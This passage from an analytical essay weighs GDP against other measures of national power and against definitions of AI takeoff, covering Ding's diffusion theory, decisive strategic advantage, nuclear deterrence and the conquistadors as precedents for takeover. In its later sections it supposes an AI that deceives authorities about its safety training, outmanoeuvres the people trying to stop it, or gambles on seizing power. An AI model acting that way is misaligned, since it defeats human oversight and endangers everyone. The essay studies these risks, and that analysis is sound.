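Beckley's measure fits the later period better than GDP does. When British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860, Britain was pulling ahead of China on Beckley's measure but was still far behind on GDP. The measure fits the first Opium War less well, because China was still ahead on it when Britain won in 1842. The estimates are rough enough that a modest revision could put Britain ahead. But Britain also had steam-powered gunboats that could sail up Chinese rivers, an advantage that no formula based on national income would measure.

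Beckley reports that net measures predict the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures. When he re-ran recent studies from leading journals, net measures also fit the data better in most of them. This is good evidence that total GDP overrates poor, populous countries, but weaker evidence for his formula, because many other ways of penalising poverty would also have lowered nineteenth-century China's ranking.

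War outcomes are also an imperfect test of power. Kitchen notes that few people would call the United States less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, although the United States failed to get what it wanted there. Outcomes also depend on how much each side cares about winning and how willing it is to bear losses.

Beckley had also stressed income per person in earlier work. Duck of Minerva's *American Relative Decline?* (2012) mocked this by suggesting that the United States should worry about Luxembourg. Multiplying income per person by total GDP avoids that problem because Luxembourg's economy is tiny, but the formula may still score middle-income countries too low. If a country's average income is 13 times the cost of bare necessities, subtracting those necessities removes only 8 percent of its GDP, yet Beckley's formula would give it a far lower score than a richer country with the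 same GDP. Low wages also make soldiers and shipyard workers cheaper to employ.

### Rivals of the United States

Lind takes a list of countries that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 and looks at what they had in common. Often they had only a quarter or a third of the leading country's GDP, yet they competed vigorously with it. She concludes that a challenger can have a much smaller economy than the leader, so asking when China will overtake the United States is the wrong test.

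The next table compares three rivals with the United States, set at 100. The Soviet total comes from Lind. The figures for Japan and China come from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which contains reviews of his book and his reply. The remaining figures are calculated from these, using populations roughly 1.2 (Soviet Union), 0.5 (Japan) and 4 (China) times America's.

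| | GDP | GDP per person | Beckley's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union at its peak | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| Japan, early 1990s, market exchange rates | 71 | 142 | 101 |
| Japan, early 1990s, adjusted for local prices | 43 | 85 | 36 |
| China, 2025, market exchange rates | 65 | 16 | 11 |

Japan has two rows because Ding puts its GDP at 71 percent of America's and its GDP per person at 85 percent. Japan had half America's population, so the two figures can't be based on the same prices. Haircuts, rents and other local services were expensive in Japan, so its economy looks much bigger at market exchange rates than after adjusting for what money could buy there. Its score is almost three times as high at market rates. For China, the adjustment makes the economy look bigger. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of a book by Beckley, notes that the International Monetary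 Fund announced in 2014 that China's GDP had passed America's after this adjustment.

On either basis, Japan scored far higher than the Soviet Union, but the Soviet Union kept up a military rivalry with the United States for decades. Beckley could fairly answer that the Soviet Union lost. Still, none of these measures shows how much a government will choose to spend on arms. Lind finds that Japan and Germany have economies large enough for great powers but seem unlikely to build the military forces required. India and Russia are close to her economic thresholds but far below the military one.

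Beckley's formula would be a poor measure of a highly automated economy's power. Two countries with the same population and the same real GDP get the same score, even if one has hundreds of times as many machines as the other. The older index has many faults, but it includes energy and steel, so it would reflect some of the difference.

Kitchen doubts that any single number can measure national power, because one kind of strength rarely converts easily into another and anyone who builds an index has to choose the weights more or less arbitrarily. He recommends studying each area of competition separately and asking what gives a country an advantage there. For arms production, that would mean looking at factories, energy and chips before GDP.

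### Ding's case for the whole economy

Ding gives slow sectors much more importance. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving for a long time and have uses in most industries. In his view, lasting economic leadership goes to the country that spreads such a technology most widely, regardless of which country invented it or dominates the most glamorous industry. A country with the best AI companies could then lose ground if its hospitals, schools and offices were slow to use AI.

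His history covers three industrial revolutions. Britain led the first because mechanisation spread through many trades, helped by a large class of engineers and by evening lectures at mechanics' institutes. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry, but American firms adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts and used basic chemical processes in many industries, and the United States became the productivity leader. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, while computers spread further through the American economy, including its services. A statistical comparison of more countries links the training of software engineers to the spread of computers.

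Ding judged the United States better placed than China in AI. China does well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, but he argued that it lags in software skills and in how many firms adopt new technology. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports his view that China is much worse at spreading technology than most commentators think. Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?* later asked him whether China's enthusiasm for open-source AI might be closing the gap.

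Ding's reviewers accept that earlier scholars paid too much attention to leading industries, but they raise several objections to his theory. Daniel Drezner says it works mainly in hindsight, because nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can get some idea from patents, by counting how many fields use a technology's vocabulary. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know beforehand which institutions spread technology well, so that the theory doesn't simply credit whatever institutions the winner had. Ding concedes that he hasn't specified this, but says that although the institutions changed over time from night lectures to computer science degrees, they all gave more people the engineering skills to use the new technology.

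David Kang thinks there are simpler explanations for Japan's failure to match the United States. Japan had far fewer people, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to equal America's total GDP. He also blames complacency and a failure to reform, noting that Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. Ding answers that Japan was a real challenger by Beckley's standard, which depends on efficiency as well as size. That answers the objection about population. But slow computerisation and a failure to reform could both have held Japan back, and one country's history isn't enough to separate their effects.

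Ding's work only partly supports step 4, the claim that power grows about as fast as GDP. He explains economic leadership, which he measures largely by productivity. Slow adoption of a technology in large sectors holds down national productivity almost automatically, but it may not hold down military power. The United States had the world's largest economy for decades before 1917 but kept only a small army. Wei and Solingen also observe that the countries best at spreading technology haven't always become dominant powers.

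Ding's theory also implies that current growth is a poor warning sign. A general-purpose technology can take decades to raise productivity, so one country may already be overtaking another while both grow at their usual rates.

All of Ding's historical cases come from economies where people did the work. A machine tool was of little use without a trained machinist, so a country that wanted to use machine tools widely had to train many machinists. In Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen ask whether AI is different, because it replaces workers quickly and might spread by copying itself. An AI that could do an engineer's whole job would supply most of the skill itself. Current systems still depend on skilled users, so Ding's argument is stronger for the next few years than for a fully automated economy.

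### What a state needs from its slow sectors

A slow civilian sector weakens a state if that sector supplies revenue, soldiers, repairs or public consent that the state can't get elsewhere. Automation would remove some of these needs much sooner than others.

If nearly all spending goes to child care, medicine and live performance, nearly all tax revenue must come from those sectors too. Slow growth then limits revenue, but the same money buys more machines as their price falls. In the earlier model of machines that build machines, the price of a machine relative to consumer goods eventually falls by almost half every year. A government that spent a steady 1 percent of GDP on machines could then buy nearly twice as many each year as the year before, even with real GDP growing by less than 1 percent a year.

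The government would not get the same savings on soldiers' pay or medical care, because these costs rise with wages in the rest of the economy. A state that spends most of its defence budget on people would therefore face the Baumol effect in its own military spending. Kitchen gives veterans' pensions as an example of military spending that can grow without adding capability.

With full automation, a government could get its resources from machines instead of taxpayers. It might have to take those resources in kind, because a tax on machine sales would raise little money if machines became so cheap that they made up a tiny share of spending. A small fraction of the machines could still equip an enormous army.

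Today's armed forces need healthy, educated recruits, so they depend on schools and hospitals even when those sectors improve slowly. Binder expects an automated arms industry to need no human workers and armies to need fewer and fewer soldiers. A small country with such an industry could then have more firepower than a much more populous country without one. That would weaken the case for including population in an index of power. But armies need more than firepower, and holding a hostile city may require soldiers long after machines have taken over most of the fighting.

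Advanced equipment is useless if nobody can maintain it. Victor Seow, another of Ding's reviewers, recalls a Russian story in which a craftsman tries to warn the tsar that soldiers are ruining their muskets by cleaning them with brick dust. A state also has to repair its power lines, ports and railways, especially after an attack, and most of the workers who do this come from civilian construction and utilities. These repairs may take a long time to automate because damage varies from place to place, just as wiring varies between old buildings.

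Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers funded by oil can often ignore their people, and he warns that full automation "could make every state a petrostate". Until that happens, voters can block permits and workers can strike, so a government that lets hospitals and schools decay may find it harder to build data centres or fight a long war.

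Even a fully automated state might not be able to ignore its population. Oil-rich governments spend heavily on subsidies and police because people who pay no taxes can still revolt. Machines might make food and policing much cheaper, but a state has to pay for them as long as it has people to govern. These are among the costs that Beckley says GDP leaves out.

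## Decisive strategic advantage from a narrow lead

Beckley, Lind and Ding study countries that gained on their rivals over decades. The argument for gradual change concludes that AI will give nobody a decisive strategic advantage, which is much larger than the gains those countries made. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable" an actor "to achieve complete world domination".

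Military superiority usually falls far short of a decisive strategic advantage. The United States had much better weapons than the Taliban and still lost. A monopoly on a technology is enough only if the technology can do what domination requires. Market dominance isn't enough either. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, points out that an AI could do more valuable work than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because many different people might control the copies. Whether a technology gives a decisive advantage also depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology able to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

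An actor could gain a decisive strategic advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world until it owned most of the world's industry. It could also gain one through a narrow lead, meaning a large advantage in one important capability, while its economy stayed much smaller than everyone else's combined. Slow real GDP growth seems to rule out outgrowing the world but has much less bearing on a narrow lead.

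### What a head start is worth

Grace reports Bostrom's finding that leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. The value of such a lead depends on how fast the capability is growing. If a capacity doubles every D years, a lead of L years multiplies it by

advantage = 2^(L/D).

| Growth of the capacity | 6-month lead | 2-year lead | 4-year lead |
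|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 1.2 | 2 | 4 |
| Doubles every year | 1.4 | 4 | 16 |
| Doubles every 4 months | 2.8 | 64 | 4,096 |

If drone production doubles every year and the rest of the economy grows slowly, a country with a two-year lead can have four times as many drones as its rival but almost the same GDP.

The formula assumes that the follower repeats the leader's growth L years later. The advantage would shrink if the follower copied the leader, and increase if growth accelerated. Suppose a capacity is inversely proportional to the time left until some date, as productivity is in Trammell's model of goods that become free. If the follower is a year behind, the leader has 1.1 times as much capacity ten years before the date, twice as much with a year to go, and 13 times as much with a month to go. Bostrom similarly thought that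 an AI project that started its takeoff slightly later than the leader might still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence.

Even a large ratio may not bring domination. The Allies far outproduced the Axis in tanks from 1942 to 1944 but still had to fight until 1945. In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. If productivity doubled every year, the team would need a lead of more than 13 years. A reader replied that the team would only have to overpower the world's armies, not its whole economy. Christiano answered that even a thousandfold gain would leave the team smaller than those armies, and that governments would be more likely to seize a very successful firm than to fall to it.

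### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) offers two arguments, both tentative. The first is that once AI can do all kinds of work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is the same for every country. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 percent of world output, another has 40 percent, and they don't trade. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only 2.5-fold, and the larger has 86 percent of world output. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98 percent.

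Trade makes it harder for a leading country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a lead in AI might raise the US share above half, since Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

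No country makes everything it needs, either. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, and argues that a leader might accept this if its economy could recover within months. That recovery time seems too optimistic for a country that would first have to learn to make its own lithography machines.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that followers can imitate new technologies, while the leader has to discover them. Competing American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the next generation of robots too. To prevent this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales. Forethought thinks a leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large,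 well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

Forethought measures all this in GDP, which could not grow explosively under a Baumol cap. But one actor could still come to own most of the world's machines. In the earlier model of machines that build machines, the state that reinvested everything came to own most of them while its new machines were still a small part of GDP. A country's industry could therefore outgrow the rest of the world's while its share of world GDP hardly changed, provided the country could make or buy every input.

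The second argument is about unclaimed resources, especially solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed this energy in proportion to the size of their economies, their relative shares would stay the same, but a country that was temporarily far ahead could make its lead permanent. It could increase its lead only if the first country to arrive could take more than its proportional share, and Forethought leaves open whether that would be possible.

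A single company would find it harder to overtake the rest of the world. Forethought imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, when the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, the company would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled once a year, as robots might at first, it would need nearly nine years even if nobody else's capital grew, which would give governments plenty of time to intervene.

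### When an early lead lasts

Whether rivals catch up depends on how quickly they can copy the leader and how much the leader gains from being ahead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two blocs competing in general AI. In simplified form, with x for the leader's advantage in technology and z for its advantage in putting AI to use,

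change in x = −a·x + b·z

change in z = c·x − d·z.

Here a and d are the rates at which the two gaps close by themselves. The leader learns from using AI, at rate b, and better technology lets it use more AI, at rate c. If computing hardware is plentiful, the lead grows when b × c is greater than a × d. In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would close quickly by themselves, at a rate of 0.2, but b and c are 0.9. The lead still grows, because b × c is 0.81 and a × d is only 0.04. If AI also speeds up its own improvement, a can become negative, and the technology gap then widens by itself.

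Income matters more when chips are scarce. A richer leader can buy more of them, use more AI and learn more from it, so the shortage can protect its lead.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with head starts of 3 to 24 months and widely varying assumptions. The blocs tended back towards parity in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 62 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded.

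These shares mostly reflect the choice of assumptions, so they aren't probabilities. Sytsma chose the rate at which the technology gap grows by itself at random, with all values from −0.3 to 0.5 equally likely. The rate was therefore positive in about five eighths of the runs, and those runs produced 96 percent of the hundredfold gaps. Only about one in 18 of the other runs reached a hundredfold gap.

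Countermeasures were also much less effective when the technology gap grew by itself. Sytsma reran cases that had ended in a hundredfold gap, but let the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's expansion. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where the technology gap didn't grow by itself, but in only 12 percent of cases where it did.

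The model has only one good, so it has no Baumol effect. A hundredfold gap after 20 years requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower, which a low cap on GDP growth would rule out. But the condition for a growing lead concerns learning and copying, so it could hold for military software even if incomes in the two blocs stayed close. Sytsma also warns that such an economic advantage wouldn't necessarily let the leader coerce anyone.

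### The conquest of Mexico and Peru

Some conquerors have won without a larger economy or army. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo collected three cases in the essay *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men. Kokotajlo doubts that horses, steel and guns were enough to explain these successes. He thinks the Spanish also had more experience with this kind of conquest, which made them better at strategy and at choosing allies.

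The allies are one reason to doubt that the Spanish conquered so much with so few soldiers. Tens of thousands of people from Tlaxcala and other cities fought against the Aztecs, and Kokotajlo himself estimates that they made up 98 percent of Cortés's army. In the discussion below Grace's post, he replied that an AI would have allies too. It might advise one side in a human war and end up in control. This is a good reply about power, because a small force that can direct other people's armies doesn't need a large army of its own. But relying on allies also means that a few hundred Spaniards didn't defeat an empire by themselves.

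The other main objection is that disease deserves much of the credit for Spanish success, as historians such as Alfred Crosby argue. Smallpox killed an Aztec emperor and many defenders before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor and his heir, and a civil war over the succession was just ending when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo argues that even a 90 percent loss of strength would leave a huge empire far stronger than a few hundred men. But an epidemic that kills commanders and divides a country can weaken it more than the deaths alone would.

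Kokotajlo's third case, which doesn't depend on disease, is Afonso de Albuquerque. With about a thousand European soldiers, he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early 1500s. But Albuquerque was trying to control trade rather than rule India or Persia, and Aden fought off his attack in 1513. Kokotajlo later read more history and said in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion hadn't changed.

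The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are good evidence that a force with a tiny fraction of its opponents' resources can sometimes win within a few years, but weaker evidence of how often this happens. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 similarly armed men, and only four survived. The Aztecs and Incas also had no warning and little time to copy Spanish methods, whereas today's great powers watch one another constantly.

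### Four years with the only atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion. US GDP between 1942 and 1945 came to roughly $820 billion at the prices of the time, so the project took about a quarter of 1 percent of it. Spending that small a share could hardly have affected the growth rate, yet it gave the US a weapon that no other country had. The project still relied on the world's largest industrial economy for its factories, electricity and engineers, so a poor country couldn't have built the bomb by spending the same share of its GDP.

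The United States then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The ratio of American to Soviet bombs was infinite, but the American arsenal was small, with about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and 50 at the end of 1948. A reader of Grace's post doubted that losing a few cities would have defeated the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing much of its army, land and industry in 1941 and 1942. The Harmon report, an American military review, estimated in 1949 that a planned attack on 70 cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but wouldn't by itself bring about surrender.

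Some people think the United States had a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. A contributor to the discussion of *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks the country could probably have stopped the Soviet Union from building a bomb. Von Neumann wanted the United States to attack before it was too late. But killing millions of people without the excuse of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* also cites the enormous expense as a reason for not attacking.

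The United States probably had too few bombs for its advantage to meet Bostrom's standard, at least before 1949. It might have delayed the Soviet bomb by force. But to keep its monopoly, it would have needed inspectors in every country that could build a reactor, and would have had to be ready to attack any country that refused them.

American leaders tried to negotiate instead. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven proposals for controlling nuclear technology between 1944 and 1946. The best known, the Baruch Plan of June 1946, failed partly because the Soviet Union expected America's allies to outvote it.

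Washington also didn't know how long its nuclear monopoly would last, although many of its decisions about diplomacy and troop numbers depended on this, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* explains. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. By 1953 it had 300 to 400 warheads, according to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, though a widely used estimate is closer to 120. The United States had more than a thousand, but it could no longer be sure of escaping retaliation.

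Bostrom thinks an AI might be more willing than a government to use a lead. Most people wouldn't bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI with different goals might. A government might hesitate less if it could disarm its rivals without killing anyone.

### Nuclear deterrence and an AI lead

Any country that seeks domination now has to deal with rivals' nuclear weapons. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who study AI and nuclear strategy at the Carnegie Endowment, said in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the main question about AI and power is whether AI can undermine deterrence. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the US has limited influence over Russia on the matters Russia cares about most, because Russia can threaten to escalate. Winter-Levy says conflicts between nuclear powers depend more on "the balance of nerves" than on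 the balance of power.

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy almost all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that control them, or shoot down whatever the rival launched. AI could help with each of these, such as by finding mobile launchers in satellite images. But the attack would have to be nearly perfect. If a rival has ten missile submarines at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each one, the attacker has only a 60 percent chance of destroying them all, and one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. The rival could also use decoys, move its launchers more often or jam the attacker's sensors. Many of these measures are cheap and don't require advanced AI.

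In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) is less confident that deterrence would survive. He argues that a perfect first strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Much of the cost of missiles and satellites is engineering and administration, which AI could take over. He thinks this might make military equipment about ten times cheaper for the leading country by the mid-2030s. That country could then build defences faster than its rival could build missiles.

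Pimpale's own example needs a hundredfold fall in costs. It starts with a $10 million interceptor that can stop a $1 million missile, and assumes the interceptor's price falls to $100,000. A tenfold saving would only bring it down to the price of the missile. But he is right that relative prices could matter more here than the size of the two economies. If relative prices changed as much as he assumes, even a richer country might be unable to restore its deterrent by buying more missiles. It could still try to sabotage the leader's AI or negotiate a treaty. Even a mistaken belief that deterrence was failing could lead governments to put their weapons on higher alert.

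### Time to copy and time to build

Copying can end a lead before the leader has built much with it. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. AI software may be even easier to copy. Forethought notes that OpenAI made systems like its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing o1 with a chart of how extra computing improved its answers. But a follower with little computing power might still be unable to run stolen software on the same scale as the leader.

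Long build times can also shrink the advantage from a software lead. Suppose AI software becomes twice as capable every four months and one country is six months ahead, so its software is 2.8 times as capable as its rival's. It uses this software to design interceptors that take three years to build. If the rival reaches the same level six months later, it can start building its own long before the leader's first interceptors are ready. If production then doubles every year, the six-month lead gives the leader only 1.4 times as many interceptors as the rival. The leader's advantage would be larger if better software also made factories work much faster, or if the rival lacked the factories altogether.

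Software that works through equipment a country already owns could avoid much of this delay. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see new sensors spreading across the oceans and have time to respond. They might not notice if an intelligence agency became much better at analysing data it already collected. The danger is greatest when AI improves faster than rivals can adapt their forces, and GDP growth has little to do with either speed. But the leader couldn't test a disarming attack on its real target, so it would have to risk its own cities on an untried system.

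## Definitions of transformative AI and takeoff that rest on GDP

Several people have used GDP growth to define the most important events in AI, although it may be a poor measure of a military lead. They wanted a threshold that outsiders could check. Transformative AI usually means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, which economic historians already measure partly by growth.

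### Four thresholds

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to forecast when developers would have enough computing power to train transformative AI. According to Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), she defined it as software that would cause "a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy" if people used it wherever that was profitable. World output grows by about 3 percent a year, so a tenfold acceleration means about 30 percent. Because the definition assumes profitable use, it concerns what the software could do, and actual growth need not reach 30 percent.

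In a 2021 report, Tom Davidson asked whether AI could plausibly cause explosive growth this century. He used the same figure, counting actual growth of 30 percent a year as explosive.

In 2018 Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He was trying to settle a dispute about how much AI would change the world before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth, since world output now takes about 25 years to double, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

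Few accelerations in history have been sharper than the one Christiano calls slow. His post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long past doublings of world output took: 600 years for the one that ended in 1570, then 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, after which growth slowed. Each doubling after the first took at least a third as long as the one before it. Kokotajlo looked further back, in work for the research group AI Impacts, and found a possible exception around 9000 BC, when farming began. Output may have doubled in about 6,000 years then, after failing to double in the previous 24,000, though the records are sparse.

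Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella suggested a lower threshold in 2025. He dismissed AI companies' own announcements of AGI and said the real test was whether the world economy grew at 10 percent.

| | Growth of world output per year | Doubling time | Must the growth happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | about 3% | 25 years | |
| Nadella's test | 10% | 7.3 years | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | 19% on average for four years, before any year of 100% | 4 years, then 1 | Yes |
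| Cotra's transformative AI | about 30% | 2.6 years | No |
| Davidson's explosive growth | 30% | 2.6 years | Yes |

### How powerful AI could miss every threshold

A Baumol cap could keep these definitions from ever being met. Jones's 19 percent gain from replacing all cognitive labour, spread over a few decades, would add less than one percentage point a year to growth. Even if the whole gain arrived in one year, it would miss the 30 percent threshold. The Baumol effect would remain even under Cotra's assumption about profitable use, which removes delays in adopting AI, so AI that could do every office job in the world might not count as transformative.

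With an elasticity of one half, output would double. If that took ten years, it would add about 7 percentage points to annual growth, enough to pass Nadella's test but none of the others.

Christiano's test can also be inconclusive, because it compares the dates of two doublings and one of them may never happen. In the earlier economy of houses and code, with half of spending on each at the start, if programmers become twice as productive every year, real GDP grows by 37 percent in the first year but only 9 percent in the sixth. It more than doubles within four years but never doubles within one, because growth keeps slowing as GDP approaches a cap of four times its original level.

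Trammell gives even odds that measured growth will never exceed about ten times its present rate. This implies that a fully automated economy has about a 50 percent chance of falling short of 30 percent growth.

Regulation could have a similar effect. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes a world in which governments keep AI out of housing and medicine. In that world, AI tools could become very strong without making most people richer, and researchers could still use them to make AI safer. A reader of *Heretical thoughts on AI* similarly argued that evidence that AI will have little economic impact counts against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, but not against one without them.

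### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's objection doesn't depend on the Baumol effect. He asks whether growth would speed up in time to be a useful warning, even if nothing capped it. His argument has five steps:

1. The date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. It may come long before any visible disaster, and it may be a gradual loss instead of a single day.
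2. Faster growth would be an effect of more capable AI. Kokotajlo doubts that anything else, such as fusion power or space mining, will speed up the world economy within 20 years.
3. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of more capable AI.
4. The two may require different abilities, and may follow those abilities after different delays.
5. Either could therefore come first, and anyone who expects them to come together needs to explain why.

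He compares forecasting AI from GDP to forecasting fossil fuel use from global temperatures, since both work backwards from an effect to its cause.

Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will quite possibly come before AI speeds up GDP growth. AI has to be cheaper than people before it can take over millions of jobs, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one very good adviser. Speeding up the whole economy also takes time, because companies have to design products, build factories and compete with established firms, whereas conquest can be quick, as when Cortés took Mexico in two years. An AI with bad aims might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked and that its critics were paranoid, without conquering anything. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI off the market, so that it hardly affected GDP.

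The first four steps are hard to dispute, but they don't establish which date comes first. Kokotajlo considers the objection that growth should speed up first because there are many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a catastrophe. He replies that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate about 30 percent of human tasks, and by then it could probably do enough to cause at least one kind of point of no return. The 30 percent is a guess, but the Baumol effect supports his reply. If the elasticity is one half and workers are free to move, automating tasks that account for 30 percent of GDP would only about double output. Spread over 20 years, that adds less than 4 percentage points a year to growth.

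He also cites the precedent of European empires, which by 1700 ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, even though world output didn't grow much faster until about 1850. A reader objected that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.4 percent a year between 1500 and 1700, nearly three times as fast as in the previous five centuries, and world population growth had doubled. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example. The objection is also a reason to watch the leading countries, since their growth may pick up well before the world's does.

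### Two scenarios and five features

Growth may also be a poor guide to how fast a takeoff is. Kokotajlo describes two scenarios in which the two come apart.

In the first scenario, new technology takes years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AI products are already very profitable, many companies compete, smaller failures have given plenty of warning, and people everywhere are worried. Then someone builds an AI powerful enough to cause a point of no return, and soon afterwards research accelerates enormously. Growth jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent, with no period at around 30 percent. This counts as a fast takeoff under Christiano's test, although people had years to prepare.

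In the second scenario, a government partners with a leading company and requisitions the country's main computing centres. They build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. At 2,000 hours a year, one such worker costs $20 million, which is far too much for most jobs but very little for a government. The AI outmanoeuvres the people who might have stopped it, and the point of no return passes quickly. Its price and a shortage of computing power then slow economic growth, so world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This takeoff therefore counts as slow under Christiano's test, although hardly anyone saw it coming.

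Kokotajlo would rather judge takeoff speed by five conditions in the period before the first likely point of no return. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that smaller failures give people a chance to learn, the important AI systems are varied rather than all versions of one model that might share the same flaw, people are worried, many projects have advanced AI, and new technology has already disrupted the world.

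These questions are much closer to what someone trying to prevent a catastrophe needs to know, but they are much harder to settle. Two people could observe the same year's events and disagree about whether the public was worried enough, and nobody could rule out that the point of no return had already passed. Kokotajlo admits that his definition is imprecise but prefers it to a precise measure of something less relevant. He later agreed with readers that his list was incomplete.

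### Why Christiano looks to GDP

Statistical agencies publish GDP on a regular schedule, and AI companies don't control the figures. GDP also covers so much activity that a company can't easily fake a 10% increase in world output, whereas it can train a model to do well on a benchmark. And since people can make money from useful AI in many ways, widely useful AI ought to show up in GDP.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build very powerful AI, and people will use it. He thought this weaker AI might produce growth of about 50 percent a year, and that growth of 100 percent would follow years later. Faster growth would then be a good indicator of other changes, including large military advantages. According to Kokotajlo, *Against GDP* didn't persuade Christiano. Christiano expects AI products to be developed much faster than earlier products,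 so they could speed up growth before much better AI replaced them.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* objects that AI could improve steadily for years while its share of the economy was too small to matter. A reply in the same discussion tests this with arithmetic. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, AI output is a perfect substitute for theirs, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 units to 300, which raises the total from 200 to 400. Four years before the start of that year, AI produced about one unit and the total was about 101. Output therefore almost doubled over those four years, and even slight growth in what people produced would complete the doubling, making the takeoff slow by Christiano's test.

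If AI output grows tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output starts when AI produces only 12.5 units. Total output has risen by about an eighth in the previous four years, so the takeoff is fast. The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI output roughly tripling each year. Revenue at the leading AI companies has been growing at about that rate, though revenue isn't the same as output. The arithmetic assumes that AI can replace people perfectly, which rules out a Baumol cap.

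### The 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, debated the doubling test with Christiano in 2021. He expected world output to keep growing at about its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone, so no year of extremely fast growth would appear in the statistics.

One of his reasons was that rules and habits limit growth more than a lack of cleverness. Scientists could design a vaccine in a day, he said, but getting permission to sell it took much longer. Similarly, a company might build an AI able both to drive any car and to end the world, and the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano replied that some places would surely let people build factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and that it would be odd for the whole world to refuse.

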